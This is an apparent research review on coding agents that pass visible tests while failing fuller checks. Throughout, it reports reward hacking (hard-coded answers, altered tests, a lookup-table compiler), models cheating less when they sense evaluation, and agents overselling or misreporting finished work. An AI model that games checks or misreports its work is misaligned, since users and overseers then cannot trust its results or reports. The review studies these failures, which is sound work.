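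GenProg produced 414 patches, of which 110 gave the right output on every test input. Of these, 104 were equivalent to deleting one piece of the program or making it stop early. Typically, only one test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature made that test pass without affecting the others. One set of patches removed a safety check from libtiff and reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Other patches deleted the instructions that release memory, so the program failed later, when it ran out of memory. Patches that deleted the starting values of variables could work on one machine and fail on another.

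Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality, to see how little GenProg's search added. Kali found patches that passed all the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. When they gave GenProg better tests, it produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests to catch those, it produced none. The better tests blocked bad patches but didn't help GenProg write correct ones. Today's agents can often write a correct fix, so better tests should help them more.

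Qi and colleagues also point out that a thin set of tests may be good enough for human developers, who understand the program and want it to work, but not for a system that accepts anything that passes. A company can run into this problem when it gives a coding agent its existing tests and rewards it for passing them.

Smith, Barr and colleagues (*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, 2015) measured the effect by using one set of tests to guide repairs and another to judge them. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs from a university programming course. When GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, were guided by the instructor's tests, the median patch from each tool passed 75% of the other tests. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break something else than to improve the program. Patches were better when the guiding tests covered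 more of the required behaviour.

One of the six programs had to return the median of three numbers. A student's version passed six of the instructor's seven tests, and GenProg repaired it using six automatically generated tests. The repaired program returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the generated tests met that condition, and its numbers were 2, 0 and 1, so the third number was the median. For 6, 2 and 8, the program returned 8 instead of 6. It passed five of the instructor's tests, one fewer than the student's version.

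The students could submit as often as they liked until the deadline, and their grade depended on how many hidden tests their last submission passed. After each attempt, they learned only how many tests it had passed. Their final programs also failed some of the independent tests, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students and the tools. Hiding the tests therefore doesn't guarantee that code will work beyond them, although ordinary beginners' mistakes could explain the students' failures just as well as working to the score could.

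### What people report most

Ehsani and colleagues' review gives a rough idea of which problems people notice, though its categories are broader than the forms above. It counts its 31 research sources separately from its 73 practitioner sources, such as company blogs and developer forums.

| Type of debt | Research sources (of 31) | Practitioner sources (of 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Code: unreadable code, bad practices | 14 | 56 |
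| Design: parts that depend on each other too closely | 2 | 30 |
| Governance: constant oversight of AI-written code | 0 | 19 |
| Fast integration: adding AI-written code without proper checks | 0 | 13 |
| Test: missing, weak or unused tests | 2 | 6 |
| Data: flaws that models pick up from poor data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt: unclear or unrecorded instructions | 8 | 5 |

Code debt, which includes copied logic, ranks first among both researchers and practitioners. After that, researchers write mostly about the model's inputs, while practitioners write mostly about dealing with its output. One developer in the review describes working quickly through a project with an AI assistant, then getting bug reports weeks later about unusual cases the assistant's code didn't handle.

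These are counts of sources that mention a problem, so they can't show how often it occurs. Company blogs make up 38 of the 73 practitioner sources, and some of the companies sell tools for finding bad code. The low count for test debt is especially hard to interpret, because a weakened test makes other faults harder to notice. The search ended in January 2026, before the release of the agents that companies use now.

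### Temporary fixes, disclosed and hidden

A temporary fix can be the right choice if the owner knows it is temporary, since a patch does most of its damage when nobody knows to replace it. In the earlier example, the durable fix was worth about 219 points to the retailer and the patch about 80. Suppose the agent installs the patch on Friday and tells the retailer it won't last, and the retailer orders the durable fix a week later. The expected value is again about 219, before counting the two extra hours of work, and the report is more likely to arrive on the first Friday.

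Human programmers make such trades too. Qi and colleagues note that developers often deal with difficult memory faults by deleting the instructions that release memory, as GenProg did. Operators who know about the resulting leak can restart the program every night, but if they don't know, the program may crash at the busiest time of the year.

A useful disclosure says what is missing and what will make the fix fail, and reaches someone who can act on it. For the temporary database key, one sentence in Friday's message would be enough: "The report uses a temporary key that expires on 1 March." A comment in the code reaches only people who open that file. Programmers often mark unfinished work with comments beginning with "TODO", which researchers call self-admitted technical debt. But a model's TODO comment may not reflect any decision. Ehsani and colleagues describe an experiment in which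 the coding assistant Copilot was given 380 prompts containing such comments and often copied them word for word into its answer, including "TODO: check divide by zero".

An agent can also hide a shortfall without saying anything plainly false. *SCATE* (2026) describes an agent that had to write tests for part of a widely used Java library. The agent reported that the tests were "generated and verified", but they exercised only 31% of the code's branches (the alternative paths a program can take), a figure the user needed in order to judge that claim.

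A note about the key doesn't raise the agent's score if the grader only checks whether the report arrives. If the grader also marks down any work that admits a weakness, the agent scores higher by leaving the note out.

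## How often does agents' code pass the check but fail a fuller one?

The rate depends mostly on what the fuller check adds. On short contest puzzles, agents' code that passed every visible test failed a similar held-out test 1% to 9% of the time. On larger programs, one leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but scored 43 to 48 points lower on tests that combined features. Maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the changes they read that had passed automated tests. All these checks took place soon after the agents finished, so the figures mainly reflect gaps in what the first check covered and leave out work that was sound at first but broke later.

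### Tests that combine features

Zhao and colleagues designed SpecBench to measure how far a good score on visible tests overstates the quality of a program. Its thirty tasks range from writing a program that reads JSON, a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code), to writing the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). The average task has 59 visible tests, each covering one feature, and 93 held-out tests that combine features. Every task comes with a reference program that passes all its tests, so a perfect score is possible.

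The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 38 percentage points. A small gap doesn't always mean the code works, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

Zhao and colleagues ran three coding agents about 2,000 times in total. Codex used GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode used several cheaper models. Visible scores were close to 100% for every model, so they barely distinguished good programs from bad ones, but held-out scores varied widely. Models that did better on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, tended to have smaller gaps between the two scores, though even the strongest had some gap.

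The gap also grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap's 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. On that trend, the 90th percentile would be about 50 points higher for the operating system than for the JSON program. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 28 points without naming a measure, but it probably describes the same trend.

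Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so the trend is a poor guide to any single task. Some small tasks have features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide into separate parts. The worst gaps differ more clearly, at 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000, so at least one large program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

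Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of ways features can interact. Ten features form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so tests of single features cover a shrinking share of what can go wrong. Part of the increase may also come from SpecBench's thinner testing of long programs. Its short tasks average 53 visible tests and its long tasks 54, although the long programs are about nine times the size. The short tasks therefore have roughly 100 lines of code per visible test, and the long ones 840. Thin testing is also common in real projects, but it is easier to fix than program size.

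### What the held-out tests caught

Zhao and colleagues found that parts that didn't work together and missed unusual cases were far more common than deliberate exploits. In one attempt at the database task, the agent wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. Each part worked alone, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. The program passed all the visible tests and about 35% of the held-out ones.

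The most blatant exploit came from Codex, which had to write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates a program into instructions a computer can run. Codex compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an existing compiler, and stored each program's output in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

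Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The run used a search method called AIDE, which asks the agent for many versions of a program and develops the most promising. AIDE compared the versions by their visible scores and selected the table, so anyone who received only the final program would not have received the compiler.

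Changing the search method didn't reliably help. Zhao and colleagues compared AIDE with Linear, which keeps revising the latest version, and Autoresearch, which also works on one version at a time but keeps the best so far. Claude Code's gap stayed between about 43 and 48 points under all three. Codex did best on the held-out tests with AIDE, but OpenCode had its largest gap with it. Longer searches didn't close the gap either, and in several settings the worst cases became worse.

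Showing agents more tests also had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. The database result is imprecise because that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth 9 points.

A much larger set of tests can still miss a whole kind of behaviour. Zhao and colleagues tried SpecBench on a separate C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. This compiler passed all of GCC's "torture" tests, more than 900 programs that developers use to check compilers for everyday use. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures came from 61 tests that supply an invalid program, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that accepts two. A C compiler should reject such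 a program, but this one often compiled it without reporting a problem. The torture tests check only that valid programs run correctly, so they couldn't reveal the fault.

In an earlier study, the same researchers had agents rewrite 43 GPU kernels, small programs that each perform one calculation on a graphics chip. The visible check timed the kernel alone, and the fuller check timed the training of a whole AI model that used it. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel ran faster alone but didn't speed up the training. The researchers counted all these cases as reward hacking, which seems too harsh, because even a genuine improvement may make no measurable difference if the kernel takes up only a tiny part of the training time.

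### More tests of the same kind

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) found a much smaller shortfall. It used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest puzzles. The agent had ten minutes per problem and worked in a folder containing the test cases and the script that ran them. It could read and edit both, so cheating was easy. Before the agent started, the researchers removed a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, to use as held-out tests.

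Nine of the problems were unfair because their tests accepted only one of several correct answers or included cases that broke the problem's rules. The table shows the number of solutions in each group for the other 145 problems.

| Agent and model | Passed all visible tests | Passed those but failed a held-out test | Hard-coded answers or altered the tests | Partial solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
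| Codex, GPT-5 | 114 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 70 | 6 | 3 | 30 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A partial solution computes the answer for some inputs and outputs a guess for the rest. For example, it might calculate the answer for small numbers and print 0 for large ones, because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues counted partial solutions as misaligned but not as reward hacking, since they can be an honest best effort. Most of Claude Code's partial solutions also failed the visible tests.

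Agents hard-coded much more often on the nine unfair problems than on the fair ones. On the unfair problems, Codex did it four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice, but nine problems are too few to rank the agents. An honest solution had little chance of passing some of the unfair tests.

Gabor and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge whether each solution cheated, given the problem and the agent's solution. The held-out tests added very little to GPT-5's verdicts. On the fair problems, human reviewers overturned one of those verdicts and found no cheating that GPT-5 had missed, though they only spot-checked the solutions that no method had flagged. The held-out tests wrongly rejected a few honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and wrongly accepted three of Claude Code's partial solutions.

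The difference from SpecBench comes largely from how the researchers chose the held-out tests. Gabor and colleagues drew theirs from the same pool as the visible ones, so a program that passes one group will usually pass the other. Suppose a problem has 33 test cases, of which 23 are visible and ten held out, and a faulty program fails each case independently with probability q. The chance that it passes all the visible tests and then fails at least one held-out test is

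(1 − q)²³ · [1 − (1 − q)¹⁰]

This is never more than about 13%, whatever the value of q, because a visible test will probably catch a common fault and the held-out tests will probably miss a rare one too. That limit doesn't apply to SpecBench, where a program whose features fail only in combination can pass every visible test and fail every held-out one.

The programs also differ in size. A typical LiveCodeBench solution has 10 to 100 lines, while SpecBench's smallest reference program has 1,500. A judge can read a contest solution in full, which probably helps explain GPT-5's good results. Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers found model judges much less accurate on changes to real software.

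### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, can object to code that passes every test. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often they would. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that has 500 past problems from open-source projects and grades solutions with automated tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests. The agents used five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

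Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also gave them 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted. This time the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with a rate of 34% scored 50%. It counted changes that failed the automated tests as rejected. After this adjustment, the models scored 24.2 points lower on average with maintainers than with the automated tests. Without it, the difference was 34.9 points.

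Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones. But the projects already contained the human changes, and METR acknowledges that maintainers may have recognised some of them. If this made maintainers more lenient, the true baseline is below 68% and the adjusted difference is smaller than 24 points.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes. Some changes didn't solve the reported problem, and some solved it but broke other code. The rest worked but were poorly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. More tests could have caught only the first two kinds of failure. Poorly written code can still work, though it makes the file harder to edit later, so the share of changes that maintainers rejected overstates how many would have failed in use. Code quality was a bigger problem for GPT-5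 than for the Anthropic models, and most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

The difference was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so pytest's larger difference could be due to a strict reviewer just as easily as to weaker tests.

METR does not conclude that agents cannot write code that maintainers would accept. The agents had one attempt at each problem, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks. The study favoured the agents in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

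Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) makes this kind of review part of the benchmark. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 open-source developers, who based the tasks on projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which describes the first version, the grade covers correctness, the quality of the agent's tests, style and whether the agent stayed within the task's scope. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and other changes receive a weighted total.

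Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest in Cognition's October comparison with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. These are average scores, not merge rates. Since no change can score more than 100%, a model that averages 45.5% must have met all the blocking criteria at least 45.5% of the time, and probably more often. Cognition doesn't report how many of the failed changes would have passed ordinary tests, so its results can't be compared directly with METR's 24 points.

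The eight models in Cognition's comparison scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1, but between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0. The new tasks involve larger changes and have 43% more blocking criteria. As in SpecBench, models that scored similarly on the easier check differed more on the harder one.

Many of the new criteria test what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the agent should work out from the request and the existing code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a parallel part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. Cognition added these criteria to catch solutions that "superficially address the prompt" but leave serious faults.

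Human-written code that a project has accepted can also fail a fuller check. While preparing the tasks, Cognition's reviewers often found that a project's own solution mishandled unusual cases, and an automated audit found a security hole in one such solution. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project accepted.

### Rates of cheating in newer models

Developers also measure how often their models cheat on tasks where cheating is likely, and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Gabor and colleagues, Anthropic tested its models on coding tasks it chose because they were prone to reward hacking. Claude Sonnet 4 failed the held-out tests 5% of the time, and an automatic classifier flagged 14% of its runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, both figures were 1%.

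The rates are much higher when cheating is the only way to pass. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the instructions discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Ordinary requests are rarely impossible, so these figures can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often a company's code will contain a cheat.

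The newest models seem to cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark of tasks where cheating is tempting, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5.

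But the low rate may be partly an effect of being tested. On one task, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line to the instructions saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 can often recognise a benchmark without being told, its measured rate will be lower than its rate in everyday use. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

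Most failures in SpecBench came from features that didn't work together, so even a large fall in cheating would close only part of the gap. Gabor and colleagues note that their own benchmark stays fixed while models improve, so a falling rate could mean that models now cheat on harder problems instead.

### Tests that reject correct work

A failed test doesn't prove that the work is bad. Suppose the retailer asks for a function that reads both date formats, and the held-out test looks for one named `parse_till_date`, a name that isn't in the request. An agent that writes a correct function named `read_date` will fail the test.

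OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports many faults of this kind in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

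Some tests required details that the request never mentioned, and some requests left out requirements or misled the agent. These faults can make correct work fail. Other tests covered too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose weak coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI agents' review. OpenAI says overly strict tests arise because programmers write them to check one particular change, whereas a benchmark needs tests that any correct solution would pass.

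The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. A high score can therefore include incomplete fixes that passed weak tests, and some of the failures may be correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro after finding serious problems in SWE-bench Verified, but has since withdrawn that recommendation.

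METR found fewer wrongful rejections in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the automated tests on 27 problems and would have accepted a change on only one. The sample was small and not random. The two results are also compatible, because an overly strict test matters only when someone submits a correct solution that it rejects, and many failing changes are simply wrong.

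Overly strict tests could also account for some of the gap in SpecBench. Zhao and colleagues' reference programs pass all the held-out tests, so the tests can be passed, but other correct programs might still fail them. The original human solutions in METR's sample also passed all of SWE-bench Verified's tests, but OpenAI still found serious flaws in that benchmark. Strictness can't explain the largest gaps, though, because no fair set of tests would have accepted a compiler that only looked up stored answers.

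## Do agents aim at the check, or do they simply make mistakes?

Some models take fewer shortcuts when they believe someone will check their work, so at least part of their bad work depends on whether they expect a check. Nobody has measured how large that part is, and much of the rest looks like habit or error.

Whether agents aim at the check matters when deciding whether to move it, because a new date changes the incentive but doesn't change habits or prevent honest mistakes. The finished code rarely shows the cause, so a better test is to change what the agent believes about the check, keep the task the same, and see whether the work changes.

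### A speed target and a missing test

The Alignment Forum study of task gaming, its term for work that only appears to complete a task, used this method. The researchers gave agents a dashboard of 18 charts with 50,000 points each and asked them to cut the drawing time from about 250 milliseconds to under 150. A script let the agents measure the time and compare the charts with the released version. The researchers told agents to mark their work as ready if they reached the target and to undo it if they didn't. But the project's own test of speed and appearance was temporarily off, and no person would review the work. Most models reached the target about one time in three.

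In 2 of 77 runs, DeepSeek v4 Pro got under the limit by changing how the charts looked, wrote in its reasoning that the project's tests wouldn't catch this, and marked the work as ready. In one of these runs, it had earlier considered and rejected the same shortcut, and at one point it discarded all its work and started again. It later argued that the request never explicitly said the charts had to stay the same.

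Such runs are rare and take about two hours, so the researchers restarted this one many times from just before the decision. When they added a notice that the missing test was back on and compulsory, the model stopped taking the shortcut. A notice that the test was still off had little effect, so a reminder about testing alone doesn't explain the change.

This is good evidence that the missing test caused the shortcut, but only in one model and one unusual run. Restarting a run just before the decision shows what the model does once it is close to cheating, but doesn't measure how often it gets that close. The researchers claim only that such cases exist.

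The same notice failed when the model had an excuse to believe it had succeeded. In another run, the computer was accidentally overloaded and the measured times jumped between 164 and 811 milliseconds. The model timed one part of the program at 129 milliseconds, guessed 20 for the rest, and concluded that the total was just under 150. It then marked the work as ready because it would pass "on a stable system", by its reasoning. When the researchers built unreliable timings into the task on purpose, the model regularly used them as a reason not to verify its result. They report that such an excuse made task gaming more than ten times as common.

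When the researchers restarted the model from just before that decision, it marked its work as ready in 73 of 96 runs with the test off and in 55 of 57 with it on. They conclude that the risk of getting caught didn't deter it. But the model may have had a more innocent reason, since marking the work as ready when the test is on is a sensible way to get a reliable measurement. The model wrote that it would keep working if the test failed. An agent that can fail a check and retry has little reason to be careful the first time.

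### Stricter graders and partial credit

The researchers also varied the grader's ability. They asked DeepSeek v4 Pro to write a program that would block changes to a project while its code contained type errors, such as passing text to a function that expects a number. The code already had 258 of these errors, and the model was supposed to get its own change past the program. In 69 of 100 runs it didn't fix them, usually because its program examined only some of the files. The model did this less often when the instructions said that a grader would read the program, and the effect was larger when the grader was a senior engineer than when it was a simple text-matching script. The model's reasoning included speculation about what each grader would detect.

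Another experiment varied how the tests were scored. The model had to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one of the six tests wrongly required it to classify 7 as not prime, so a correct function would fail that test. The model special-cased the tests more than ten times as often when one failure meant a score of zero as when a correct function could earn five-sixths of the marks. Letting the model ask the user a question cut the rate of special-casing from 12.2% to 0.4%. In Austin's model of programmers under deadlines, too, honesty about a shortfall is more likely when it is penalised less.

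The results so far on missing tests, excuses, graders and partial credit concern only DeepSeek v4 Pro. The study found a similar response in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which took fewer shortcuts when told that a review would cover more of its work. But a partial review could make matters worse by prompting more cosmetic work. In a number-guessing game, the model cheated in 41 of 98 runs. When the researchers said a grader would also read its log of guesses, it cheated in 45 of 94 runs and invented log entries in 26 of those.

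### Overselling and stopping early

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reached a broader conclusion from using the models. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he argues that current models oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished.

In one example, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to change how a program handles several jobs at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described keeping the old functions as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, the model said it hadn't.

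Instructions to be thorough often failed. Greenblatt gave the model a checklist and told it to stop only after declaring the checklist complete, but the model sometimes declared it complete when it wasn't. It also blamed time limits that didn't exist.

Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that it comes from training on hard-to-grade tasks, where work that looks finished is rewarded. On this view, the models have learned a mix of tendencies that were rewarded in training, and they aren't sabotaging anything or pursuing one clear goal.

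The argument rests mostly on Greenblatt's own use of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and on other people's impressions. Greenblatt often ran agents unsupervised on very difficult tasks and expects far fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. Greenblatt says it is often unclear whether a failure reflects a model's motives or its lack of skill. Opus 4.6 left work badly unfinished less often, but Greenblatt attributes this mainly to its ability to handle five times as much text at once. Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced or at least no longer a main obstacle, but expected it to persist on work that even experts struggle to judge.

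The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, disputes that these models are pursuing anything. The post distinguishes reflexes, which stay the same whatever the model learns about its situation, from the flexible pursuit of reward. A model trying to please Greenblatt would stop overselling once it understood that Greenblatt disliked overselling. According to nostalgebraist, Opus can readily acknowledge the dislike and still oversell.

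nostalgebraist suggests that models chase scores when a task looks like a graded exercise and behave differently in ordinary conversation. The evidence is informal. Claude gave narrower, worse results when it saw a running score than when it read the same marking criteria as a description of what nostalgebraist wanted. If the idea is right, the retailer's agent might work more honestly for a manager who explains what the report is for than for an automated system that returns a pass or a fail.

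### Complaints about laziness

Users have described similar behaviour as laziness. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, gives an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user gave Claude Code 80 files to check and repair. It reported finishing all of them but had opened only 11. Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded in April 2026 that the tool was cutting its reasoning short and choosing the easiest action over the best one.

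Anthropic blamed Claude Code's settings and a bug. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium on 4 March because some users faced long delays, and reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it changed how Claude Code stores earlier work for reuse, which introduced a bug that it fixed on 10 April. On 16 April it told the models to be less wordy. It found that this and other changes to their instructions had made the code worse, and removed the instruction four days later. Programmers who used the models directly, not through Claude Code, were unaffected.

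This explanation makes such complaints weaker evidence about motives. The quality of the work fell for weeks even though users hadn't changed how they checked it, and Anthropic could undo the damage without retraining the models. A sudden rise in complaints may therefore be due more to a setting than to what a model learned in training.

Other explanations in Nolan's article do involve training. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, says human graders preferred long answers, which taught models to write more. Developers then pushed models to be brief because long answers cost more, and pushing too hard leads models to do less than users asked. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also points to training that discourages heavy use of computing power.

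### The case for ordinary error

Limited skill or too little thought is enough to explain much bad work. In SpecBench, more capable models tended to have smaller gaps between their results on visible and held-out tests, and most failures came from parts that didn't work together. bcherny, a developer of Claude Code, examined five sessions in which the reasoning setting was high. The model had invented details, such as part of a version identifier, on turns where it produced no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. An agent aiming at a check would have no obvious reason to invent details only on the turns where it didn't reason.

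Misleading reports also often appear without any sign of a plan. In the Alignment Forum study, DeepSeek v4 Pro invented a speed measurement in 38 of 100 repeats of one final step, though it had not discussed inventing one in its reasoning. The researchers saw the same lack of planning across several tasks and many models. Agents also sometimes kept working when it wouldn't help them pass a check. DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash often went on speeding up the dashboard after receiving a notice that the project would delete their work and needed nothing more from them.

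But an agent can respond to grading without writing about it. *Separating cheating and aversion in task gaming* repeated the type-error task on Qwen-3-Coder-30B, a model that doesn't write out its reasoning. With 10 errors in the code, the model gave up in 58 of 100 runs, nearly always after trying some repairs. With 258 errors, it gave up in 76, and in 71 of those it hadn't edited the code. Its rate of cheating didn't rise detectably with the number of errors.

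The researchers then added a note about grading to the version with 258 errors. When they promised marks for each error fixed, the model began genuine repairs in 41 of 100 runs, compared with 1 of 100 when they said that only a complete solution would count. It finished none of these repairs, and it cheated in 12 runs under each rule. It mentioned grading in only 7 of the 100 runs with partial credit.

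The post describes giving up as a reflex triggered by the number of errors. A reflex can't be the whole explanation if a note about marks so often prevents the model from giving up. But the note may have worked as an instruction, because a model told that partial repairs earn marks also learns that partial repairs are worth making. Any experiment that announces a grader in the instructions has this weakness, because a model that cares about the user and one that cares about its score both have a reason to behave differently.

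In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes behavior between error and cheating. While training and testing coding agents, Fu saw them guess which tests a grader would run, write a few easy tests of their own, and stop as soon as those passed. The agents didn't exploit any loophole, but they left unusual cases uncovered. Fu says the problem tends to get worse in larger and more capable models, which seems to conflict with SpecBench. Both could be true if greater skill removes many mistakes while further training makes models focus more on the grader.

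### When the grader and the developer disagree

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test whether a model follows its grader or its developer. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

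The models were unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3, trained for ability with no safety training. A copy of a late version that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for a copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The documents seem to have made honesty more prominent for both copies, so the difference between their rates is more informative than either rate alone.

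Putting the beliefs into training documents also reduced the risk that the models would recognise a stated preference as a test. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the late version followed the grader's supposed preferences more than the early one did, even on trivial matters such as quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in GPT-OSS-120B. Training the model to cheat on tests, without teaching it to seek the grader's favour, raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

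This is the strongest evidence that not all bad work is error, because a lack of skill can't explain why two copies of one model behave so differently. Released models may not respond as strongly, since they also receive safety training. nostalgebraist accepts that models can adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but expects this mainly in settings that resemble graded exercises. Many automated coding systems do, so a company that gives its agents a task and a pass mark has more reason to worry than someone asking for advice.

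### What a check in a month should change

Suppose the retailer tells the agent on Friday that someone will check the report again in a month. An agent that aims at the check should respond differently from one that simply makes mistakes. Comparing this case with one where the agent faces a second, fuller check on Friday helps to tell the two apart.

| What drives the agent | Told of a fuller check on Friday | Told of another check in a month |
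|---|---|---|
| Its score for this task | Fewer faults that Friday's check could find | More durable work only if it believes the later result affects the score |
| A wish to remain in use | Fewer faults that Friday's check could find | More durable work, because a later failure might lead the retailer to replace it |
| A fixed habit | No change | No change |
| Lack of skill or care | Little change, unless the message prompts more careful work | Much the same as for Friday |

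The first two rows follow a distinction in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* between a model that seeks high reward in the current episode and one that seeks to be deployed. Many training episodes last much less than a month, so the first kind of model may have learned that later results don't count. A habit could also depend on a cue. If the word "check" alone makes a model more careful, both messages will help and the date will make no difference.

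No published experiment appears to have tried this. The Alignment Forum study proposes a similar experiment, which would train one copy of a model to believe that people audit agents' work after it joins the project and another to believe that they almost never do, then compare how often each copy games the dashboard task. Testing the effect of timing would require two more copies that expect the same audit on different dates. It would also require a task in which fragile work can pass the first check and fail before the second, like the nightly report with its temporary key.

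## What does agents' code cost the people and agents who build on it?

When a coding agent inherits another agent's code, most of the measured harm comes from faults already in it. In the best-controlled comparison so far, agents did clearly worse when the inherited code had failed earlier tests, but when the code had passed them, agents did no worse than on human code. The evidence about people is weaker. People still make most of the later changes to agents' code in open-source projects, but studies disagree about whether that code needs more bug fixes than human code, partly because researchers count and classify the changes differently.

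### Programs that agents extend themselves

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then repeatedly extend them. The benchmark has 36 problems with three to eight checkpoints each, 196 in total. At each checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and its own earlier program, but not its earlier conversation, so it has to figure out how the program works from the code.

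In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching source code. The first checkpoint covers only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python's rules through the whole program has to rewrite much of it later, while one that keeps each language's rules in one place only has to add rules for the new languages.

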